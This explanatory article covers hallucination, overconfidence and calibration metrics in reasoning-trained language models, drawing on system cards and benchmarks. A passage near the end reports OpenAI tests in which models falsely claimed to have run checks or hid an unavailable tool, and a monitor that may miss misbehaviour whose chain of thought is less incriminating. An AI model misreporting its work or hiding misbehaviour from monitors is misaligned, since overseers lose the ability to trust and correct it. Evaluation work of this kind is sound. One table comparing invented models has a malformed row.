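# Overconfidence and hallucination in reasoning-trained language models

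## What do hallucination, confidence and reasoning training mean, and how are they measured?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply usually reads well but is sometimes false. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is commonly called a hallucination. Since 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they reply and solve many more problems in mathematics and programming than earlier models did. Researchers disagree on whether they are also more truthful. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare two early reports in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on a test of factual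 recall, while OpenAI observed more hallucination in its reasoning model o3 than in the earlier o1.

Both reports can be true, because a model can give more right answers and also more false ones. What counts as "unsupported" also depends on the task. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates factuality (whether a claim is correct) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied document supports it). A true statement can still count as a hallucination if the task was to stick to a document. Closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or documents, test only factuality.

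### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the model family behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used plain web pages and e-books. A model picks up most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. A pretrained model continues a text in a likely way, which is not the same as answering a question, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares it to autocomplete.

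Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. For ordinary chat models, the reward often comes from a separate model trained on human preferences.

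A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a juggler who has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. Asked for the number of blue golf balls, the model first writes that 16 / 2 = 8 balls are golf balls, then that 8 / 2 = 4 are blue. Users could get older models to do this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model does it unprompted and at much greater length. For example, DeepSeek let R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, write up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later 65,536. A model's reasoning budget is how much it may or must write. Yu and colleagues caution that the chain need not record the computation that produced the answer.

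Models learn to write such chains largely through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a simple program can compare the answer with a known result or run the code against test cases. The method is therefore also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same question.

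One update on one question goes as follows. The model writes several complete responses, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1-Zero; *Through the Valley* (2025), an experiment on small models, sampled eight. A checker looks at the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then converts the reward $r_i$ of each response into an "advantage":

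$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses. Suppose two of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, weighted by the advantage, with a clipping rule that limits the credit for very large changes. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the question has no effect.

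The reward depends only on the last line of a response but applies to the entire response. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a response whose final answer, "Mount Everest", is correct, but whose chain of thought at one point places the mountain in Arizona and makes it 3,000 metres tall. The model drops both claims before it answers, but the update still makes them more probable, along with everything else in the response. DeepSeek added a format reward with the same weight as the accuracy reward, but it only checks that the chain of thought sits between the right markers. Process rewards score each reasoning step separately, but DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or final answers, because it had seen models find ways to exploit them. An outcome reward also gives "I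 don't know" a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Not every reasoning model goes through this stage, and Yao and colleagues sort them by training pipeline. Most leading developers use supervised fine-tuning followed by outcome-reward reinforcement learning, which *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant recipe. R1, Qwen3-32B and the GLM-Z1 models belong to this group. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand worked chains of thought (the "cold start"), then applied reinforcement learning. Next came another round of fine-tuning that mixed reasoning with ordinary material, then a last round of reinforcement learning in which learned reward models also scored helpfulness and harmlessness. So even R1, the standard example of outcome-reward training, did not learn from outcome rewards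 alone.

Developers can also skip the fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. During training, the best-known model of this type, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but its reasoning chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to Yao and colleagues, such models are mostly used to generate training data for other models.

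In distillation, the developer fine-tunes a smaller model on chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model, without using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made several models this way from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, and people who say they run "DeepSeek-R1" on their own machine often mean one of these.

To find out how any of these pipelines changed a model's truthfulness, one would compare the trained model with its starting model. This is not always possible. Yao and colleagues had no affordable way to run DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same pretrained base but has had its own post-training. Yu and colleagues point out that data, rewards and optimisation often change together, so a label such as "RL-only" describes a training recipe without identifying which part of it caused a change.

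### Right, wrong and abstained

When asked a factual question with a single short answer, a model can be right, be wrong, or abstain, meaning it declines to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 closed-book questions in which a language model sorts responses into these three categories. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is right and "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. "I don't know" is an abstention, and so is advice to look it up online. A false answer counts as wrong even when hedged, as when a response names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, though it isn't sure.

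Write $R$, $W$ and $N$ for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Published "hallucination rates" generally put $W$ on top and differ in what they put underneath:

$$\text{overall error rate} = \frac{W}{R+W+N}$$

$$\text{error rate on attempts} = \frac{W}{R+W}$$

$$\text{failure-to-abstain rate} = \frac{W}{W+N}$$

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. The error rate on attempts is the share of the model's answers that are false. SimpleQA reports the share that are correct, which it calls "correct given attempted". Among questions the model did not get right, the failure-to-abstain rate is the share on which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining.

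Take two invented models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 35% |
| Error rate on attempts | 29% | 37% |
| Failure-to-abstain rate | 87.5% for B, against | 40% for A |

| The same rate, each under its own model | 40% | 87.5% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A and would rank higher on any leaderboard that counts right answers, but it is worse on all three error measures. It abstains 25 fewer times than A, and gives ten more right answers and fifteen more wrong ones. We would see the same results if B were A with most of its abstentions turned into guesses, two in five of them correct.

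Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong one. A then scores higher than B if $p$ is greater than two-thirds. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions, sets $p$ at 1 for its main index, which would give A 30 and B 25.

"Hallucination rate" means different fractions in different benchmarks. In AA-Omniscience, it is the failure-to-abstain rate with partly correct answers added to the denominator. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about entities in a knowledge graph, it is the overall error rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of questions correctly on KGHaluBench, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% because Llama abstained much more. The same results give failure-to-abstain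 rates of about 49% and 96%.

The measures can also rank real models in opposite orders. In AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a failure-to-abstain rate of 26%, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a failure-to-abstain rate near 49%, and answered about 31% wrongly. Haiku looks safer by both its failure-to-abstain rate and its share of wrong answers. But leaving partly correct answers aside, roughly 58% of the answers Haiku attempted were false, against 46% for Opus. A small model that can answer few questions correctly, but usually abstains on the rest, will produce this pattern.

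Error measures are hard to interpret without accuracy. A model that abstained from every question would have an overall error rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that it would have come fourth of the 36 models on their index. Jackson and colleagues also instruct models to answer only if they are confident, and models may well abstain less without that instruction. Accuracy is equally hard to interpret without an error measure. Yao and colleagues draw their conclusions about hallucination from the share of right answers, which could fall because a model gives more false answers or because it abstains more often.

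### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is a finer signal than abstention, which is all or nothing. It is the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers, and much of the literature calls it "verbalized confidence". Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess together with a percentage, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) had models end their response with the answer and a confidence after the chain of thought. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it, since the model has different information in each case. Researchers can also infer confidence without asking for it. For instance, Wei and colleagues also asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came back. The two measures can differ, since a model may give the same answer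 every time and still report 60% confidence.

Let $c$ be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c) = c$$

so that of all the answers it gives at 75%, three-quarters are right. It is overconfident if its average stated confidence is above its share of right answers. The OpenAI models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 all overstated their confidence, although higher confidence did go with higher accuracy.

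Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which took the measure from work by Naeini and colleagues two years earlier, sorts the answers into $M$ groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

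Here $B_m$ is a group and $n$ the number of answers. The Brier score skips the grouping and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so that lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 5.7, which divided by twenty answers gives a Brier score of 0.285. Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

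The Brier score has a useful breakdown. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term is the expected penalty from uncertainty, which remains even when the stated confidence is accurate, and the second is the added penalty for misreporting that uncertainty. In the example $p$ is 0.6 throughout, so the expected penalty is at least 0.24 for every answer. Misreporting adds 0.09 for the 90% group, which brings its penalty to 0.33. Averaging this with the other group's 0.24 gives 0.285, as before.

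ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence does not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 60% for all twenty answers, for example, its ECE would be exactly zero and its Brier score 0.24. *CALIBER* and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both warn of this case. Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The twenty answers above score 0.5 in both versions. In the first version, the answers given 90% are right no more often than the rest, and in the second, all the answers have the same confidence. *Let the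 Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the Brier score as measuring both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which makes it the safer choice if only one number is available.

A less obvious problem is that ECE changes with a model's accuracy even when its stated confidences stay the same. If the model above learns more facts and now gets nine of its ten answers at 90% right, its ECE drops from 0.15 to zero. If the original model takes a harder test and gets only three answers in each group right, its ECE rises to 0.45. When no group is underconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so each point gained in accuracy lowers ECE by a point.

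Wang and colleagues gave two mathematics tests, one much harder than the other, to a version of Qwen3-8B that had already had training meant to improve its calibration. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Reasoning training usually raises accuracy on mathematics, so a reasoning model may have a lower ECE than its starting model only because it solves more problems. To tell whether it has also become better at judging its own answers, one needs the accuracy, the average confidence and preferably the AUROC as well.

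### False statements in the chain and in the answer

All of these measures look at the final answer, but a reasoning model writes a lot before it, and much of that can be false. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on factual questions, then used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the claims from the chains of thought and check them against a reference text or web sources. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the chains contained a false fact. These figures are rough because they come from a single automated judge. They also rest on a broad definition that counts a false claim even if the model withdraws it a sentence later, though a guess that the model raises and then drops may not have been "presented as fact".

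Conversely, the error types in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) include correct chains of thought that end in a wrong answer, and chains that reach the right answer but then continue and abandon it. Yao and colleagues use the term "think-answer mismatch" for final answers that do not follow from the preceding chain of thought.

False facts in the reasoning chain and false final answers tend to occur together. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) sampled many responses to each question and found that, even on the same question, responses with at least one false fact in the chain reached the right answer less often than those with none. Since the responses compared answer the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. It does not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, as Yu and colleagues point out, because nobody inserted or removed a fact to see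 what would change.

Stated confidence normally refers only to the final answer, and it can be wrong independently of errors in the answer or the reasoning. If the model that placed Mount Everest in Arizona had given its correct final answer with 95% confidence, its Brier score on that question would have been 0.0025, close to the perfect score of 0, despite the false geography. A model that answers every question with 20% confidence and is right one time in five is perfectly calibrated, even though 80% of its answers are wrong.

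## What have developers reported about hallucination in their own reasoning models?

Developers publish most of their hallucination figures in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their safety tests. The figures that set off much of the debate are in the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI compared the two models with o1, its earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about publicly available facts about people. On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 (0.59 against 0.47), but its hallucination rate was about twice as high (0.33 against 0.16). o4-mini, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 0.36 and a hallucination rate of 0.48.

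OpenAI ran these tests without web access, according to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a page it set up a month later. o3 and o4-mini can search the web in ordinary use, and OpenAI expected browsing to improve some of the scores.

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its small size, since smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It described this effect as minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said the cause needed more research.

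### Do more claims account for the rise?

OpenAI did not report how often the models abstained, but one can estimate it from the accuracy and hallucination rates. The card describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy "on attempted answers". If both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 1, but for o1 they add up to 0.63. They are more likely shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. This is an assumption, because OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, and its grader may have had a separate category for partly correct answers. On that assumption, 100 questions divide as follows.

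| | o1, PersonQA | o3, PersonQA | o4-mini, PersonQA | o1, SimpleQA | o3, SimpleQA | o4-mini, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| Abstained (inferred) | 37 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate on attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% | 48% | 51% | 80% |
| Failure-to-abstain rate | 30% | 80% | 75% | 83% | 100% | 99% |

o3 did make many more claims. It attempted 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions, and o1 attempted 63. If o3 had answered its 92 questions as reliably as o1 answered its 63, it would have got about 23 wrong, seven more than o1. It got 33 wrong, so the other ten come from a higher error rate on attempts. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation: applying o3's error rate to o1's 63 attempts first assigns about seven of the extra errors to lower reliability and ten to the extra attempts. Either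 way, the larger number of claims explains roughly half of the rise.

The other half is harder to interpret because the card gives only totals, not results for individual questions. o3 may have got questions wrong that o1 got right. Or it may have done as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, then guessed on 29 more, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. Those extra questions would be harder than average, since o1 had abstained from them, and that alone would raise the error rate on attempts. The totals fit this second account exactly, so they can't show that o3 knew less than o1 about anything. They do show that o3 was much more willing to guess.

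The effect on SimpleQA looks minor mainly because o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, so the attempt rate could not rise much. o3 attempted nearly all of them, but only two of its nine extra attempts per 100 questions were correct, a smaller share than on PersonQA. Under the scoring rule of Wei and colleagues, o3 scores higher than o1 on PersonQA only if the penalty $p$ for a wrong answer is below about 0.7, and on SimpleQA only if it is below about 0.3.

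Size does not fully explain o4-mini's result either. A smaller model should get fewer questions right, and o4-mini did get fewer PersonQA questions right than o1. But it also attempted more of them, 84% against 63%. Small models can decline questions they can't answer correctly, as Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly did on AA-Omniscience.

OpenAI described PersonQA in one sentence, without giving the number of questions, any examples, the prompt or the grading rules. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, wrote that no further details seemed to have been shared, and doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it got. Even with only 100 questions, the gap between 16% and 33% would be almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The missing prompt matters more than the missing question count, because instructions can change how often a model abstains. Oddly, o1 abstained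 on 37% of PersonQA but only 9% of SimpleQA. Some of the PersonQA abstentions could reflect caution about discussing private individuals, whether or not the model knew the answer.

The comparison between o1 and o3 shows that one developer's later model was less cautious than its earlier one. Both are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show what reasoning training does to a model that has had none.

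### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before replying. DeepSeek did not report whether R1 gave more or fewer wrong answers than V3, so the higher score may not mean that R1 hallucinates less. o3 also answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, even though it hallucinated more.

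R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese version of the same test, compared with 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score to it refusing some questions after safety training, so the score is weak evidence about what the model knew.

The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reports results on SimpleQA without web access. GPT-5 with thinking, the version that reasons before replying, had an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.40, compared with 0.54 and 0.46 for o3. GPT-5 therefore gave six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If the remaining responses were abstentions, five of those six became abstentions and only one became a right answer.

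The other test used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on and a language model checking the replies for errors. The share of false claims was 65% lower than for o3, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 78% lower. OpenAI bases its case for a more truthful model on these reductions, which are much larger than the 13% reduction on SimpleQA. Search may explain part of the difference, since a model that looks things up relies less on its memory. But the questions and the unit of measurement also changed, so it isn't possible to say how much search contributed.

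OpenAI reported a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.51 for o3 in its April system card and 0.46 in its August one. In April it had warned that figures for models already in service come from their latest versions and may vary slightly. The five-point change is nearly as large as the six-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 in August, so comparing o3's April rate with GPT-5's August rate would make the improvement look almost twice as large.

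Progress after that was uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI compared three generations of its reasoning models on thousands of prompts modelled on ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made at least one major error in 7.3% of its replies, GPT-5.1 Thinking in 8.8% and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 5.8%. The share of individual claims that were false was 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%, respectively. These rates are much lower because a reply can contain dozens of claims. Neither set can be compared directly with SimpleQA rates, which are measured per question.

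### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's system card no longer included PersonQA or SimpleQA in its hallucination section. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test there, on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the gain is largest when the models reason very little. The rates appear only in a chart, and OpenAI doesn't state whether the models could search. On 22 September it added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card, with the same test and much the same conclusion.

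OpenAI warns that the error rates on these conversations are far higher than in normal use, because it picked conversations that tend to produce errors. This selection also favours whichever model is new. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with no questions in common. If both are tested only on the ten that the older model got wrong, the older one fails every time and the newer one never does, although they are equally reliable. The effect in OpenAI's test must be weaker, since models share many errors and the flagged conversations come from "prior models" that OpenAI does not list. OpenAI accepts the same reasoning elsewhere in the card. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and OpenAI calls this expected because it had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models.

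The hallucination figure that the press picked up came from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark probably measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, so a model could score well and still get facts wrong. The scores appear among the alignment results, and the nearby text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that counts such claims. OpenAI also says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio between the two scores (2.9).

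The figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from launch day. The first copies had 4.2% and 12.2%, a copy from later that afternoon had 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original pair. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That is a reasonable defence for a score near 60%, but two points is about half of a 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about this benchmark and omits the number of test items.

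OpenAI has more informative results on whether its models are honest about their own work. In one test, it gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final reply doesn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI counts false reports in coding tasks, such as claims to have run a check that never took place. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. Both tests deliberately provoke dishonesty and leave out the standard instructions OpenAI uses to discourage it, so the ratios between models are more useful than the absolute rates.

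OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had an automated monitor flag misbehaviour. Low-severity flags, which include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, appeared on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI lists concealed uncertainty among the categories that fell. Of the results in the card, this comes closest to measuring overconfidence in ordinary work, but the monitor judged the models by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of the decline in flags could be because its misbehaviour is less visible there.

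### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not publish one overall hallucination rate. It separately tests factual recall, whether a model invents file contents or tools, and whether it corrects a user whose question rests on a false premise. Another test, MASK, checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy, because a model can stand by a false belief.

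Anthropic's factual tests count abstentions, which makes the results easier to interpret than OpenAI's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge in several languages. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions, the lowest share of any model in the comparison, and unsure on 55.2%. It was therefore right on about 33% of all questions and wrong on 27% of those it attempted. By contrast, o3 answered nearly every question on SimpleQA and was wrong half the time, although the tests differ too much to rank the models. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version, Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly, against about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6.

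On questions with a false premise, Mythos Preview was honest 80.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 76.0%. Anthropic had made this test harder since its earlier system cards, so these scores aren't comparable with the older ones. In a general assessment of Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic tends to compare each release with the previous model in the same line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mainly compares it with Opus 5 on standard safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, mainly uses Mythos 5 for comparison. Anthropic ran the standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use directly. These comparisons are fine for judging one upgrade, but linking them into a longer trend would require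 the tests to stay the same from card to card, and the false-premise test changed.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. The model leads the newest version of AA-Omniscience, an outside test, with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

### Why the figures don't form a series

OpenAI's figures also can't be compared across all its reasoning models, because the tests changed. The April 2025 card gives PersonQA results for o1, o3 and o4-mini, and SimpleQA results extend to GPT-5, but the hallucination section of the Astra card includes neither test. In between, OpenAI switched to ChatGPT-style prompts and then to user-flagged conversations. It had explained in its *Safety evaluations hub* that it replaces tests once they become "saturated", meaning that they no longer show meaningful differences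 between models. SimpleQA may be saturated for models that can search, but neither test was saturated without search in 2025, when o3 still got a third of PersonQA and half of SimpleQA wrong. The cards don't show whether Astra, without search, would have a lower hallucination rate on PersonQA than o1's 16%.

The size of an improvement also depends heavily on which prompts a developer chooses. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, a default ChatGPT model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both figures are relative reductions, so without the starting rates a reader can't tell how often either model is wrong.

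A developer could learn more by running the same model with reasoning switched on and off, since the parameters would not change. OpenAI did this with Astra for other purposes in its system card, but it has no current plans to offer the setting to users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, always reasons before it replies, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Outsiders who want to make the comparison have to use other models, often ones with openly available parameters.

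## What do independent benchmarks show?

Independent testers can put the same questions to every developer's models, so their results are easier to compare than system-card figures. One of the most useful of these tests is AA-Omniscience, which the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The company has kept a public leaderboard since.

### How AA-Omniscience works

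Jackson and colleagues designed the benchmark to have short questions that only an expert in the field could answer. An automated agent running on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative documents and wrote questions about them, then rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on knowing a particular source. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. One asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

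A model sees each question once, without search or documents. It is told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong, while a response stating that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. A response that admits ignorance and then suggests two names also counts as an abstention, even if one of them is right, although SimpleQA is stricter about hedged guesses.

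With $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong ones, $P$ partly correct ones and $N$ abstentions, the main measure is

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{R-W}{R+W+P+N}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate is the failure-to-abstain rate with partly correct answers added to the denominator, or $W/(W+P+N)$.

Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set hard. The error rates are therefore much higher than a user would see with everyday questions. All the questions are in English. GPT-5 wrote them, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour models from the same family.

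### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. Of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly. It answered 37 of the other 43 (86%) wrongly, and abstained or was partly right on the remaining six. Its net score was 57 − 37 = 20.

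Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had lower hallucination rates and higher net scores. Readers can calculate the other figures from the hallucination rate and net score.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Wrong | 37 | 22 | 20 |
| Abstained or partly right | 6 | 22 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 50% | 36% |
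| Error rate on attempts (approximate) | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Net score | 20 | 33 | 26 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

Gemini gave about two fewer right answers than GPT-5.5 and 15 fewer wrong ones, so a user would be better off switching to Gemini unless a wrong answer does them almost no harm. Opus had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini, but the answers it gave were about as reliable as Gemini's.

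The hallucination rate can also rise while the number of false answers falls. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate but gave a quarter fewer false answers.

This happens because the calculation leaves out right answers. Suppose Model A from the earlier invented example, which had 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline. Its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though it makes no new mistakes. Someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them needs the overall error rate.

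### Version 1.1 and the latest figures

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original questions with version 1.1. It removed questions that it had published or that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The new test has 3,000 private questions, half as many as before, according to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

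Net scores were 2 points lower on average in version 1.1, but the median difference was only 0.6, so most models' scores barely changed while a few fell much further. A model that had seen the published questions in training would lose more than others when those questions were removed, though Artificial Analysis attributes the generally lower scores to the removal of easy questions.

Removing easy questions should have little effect on hallucination rates, because questions a model answered correctly count towards its accuracy and net score but not its hallucination rate. If a model's rate appears to jump between October and November 2026, the more likely causes are the new and corrected questions, or a comparison between two effort settings of the model.

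In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the old version, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. On version 1.1 its accuracy is 68% and its net score is 46, which implies a rate of about 69%. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores to whole points, so either estimate could be off by about four points, and the two rates may well be the same.

The leaderboard for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, had these results in early November 2026. Estimates have "about" or a range.

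| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% | below 50% |
| Overall error rate | about 5% | about 22% | about 2–4% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% | 4% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 | 46 or lower |

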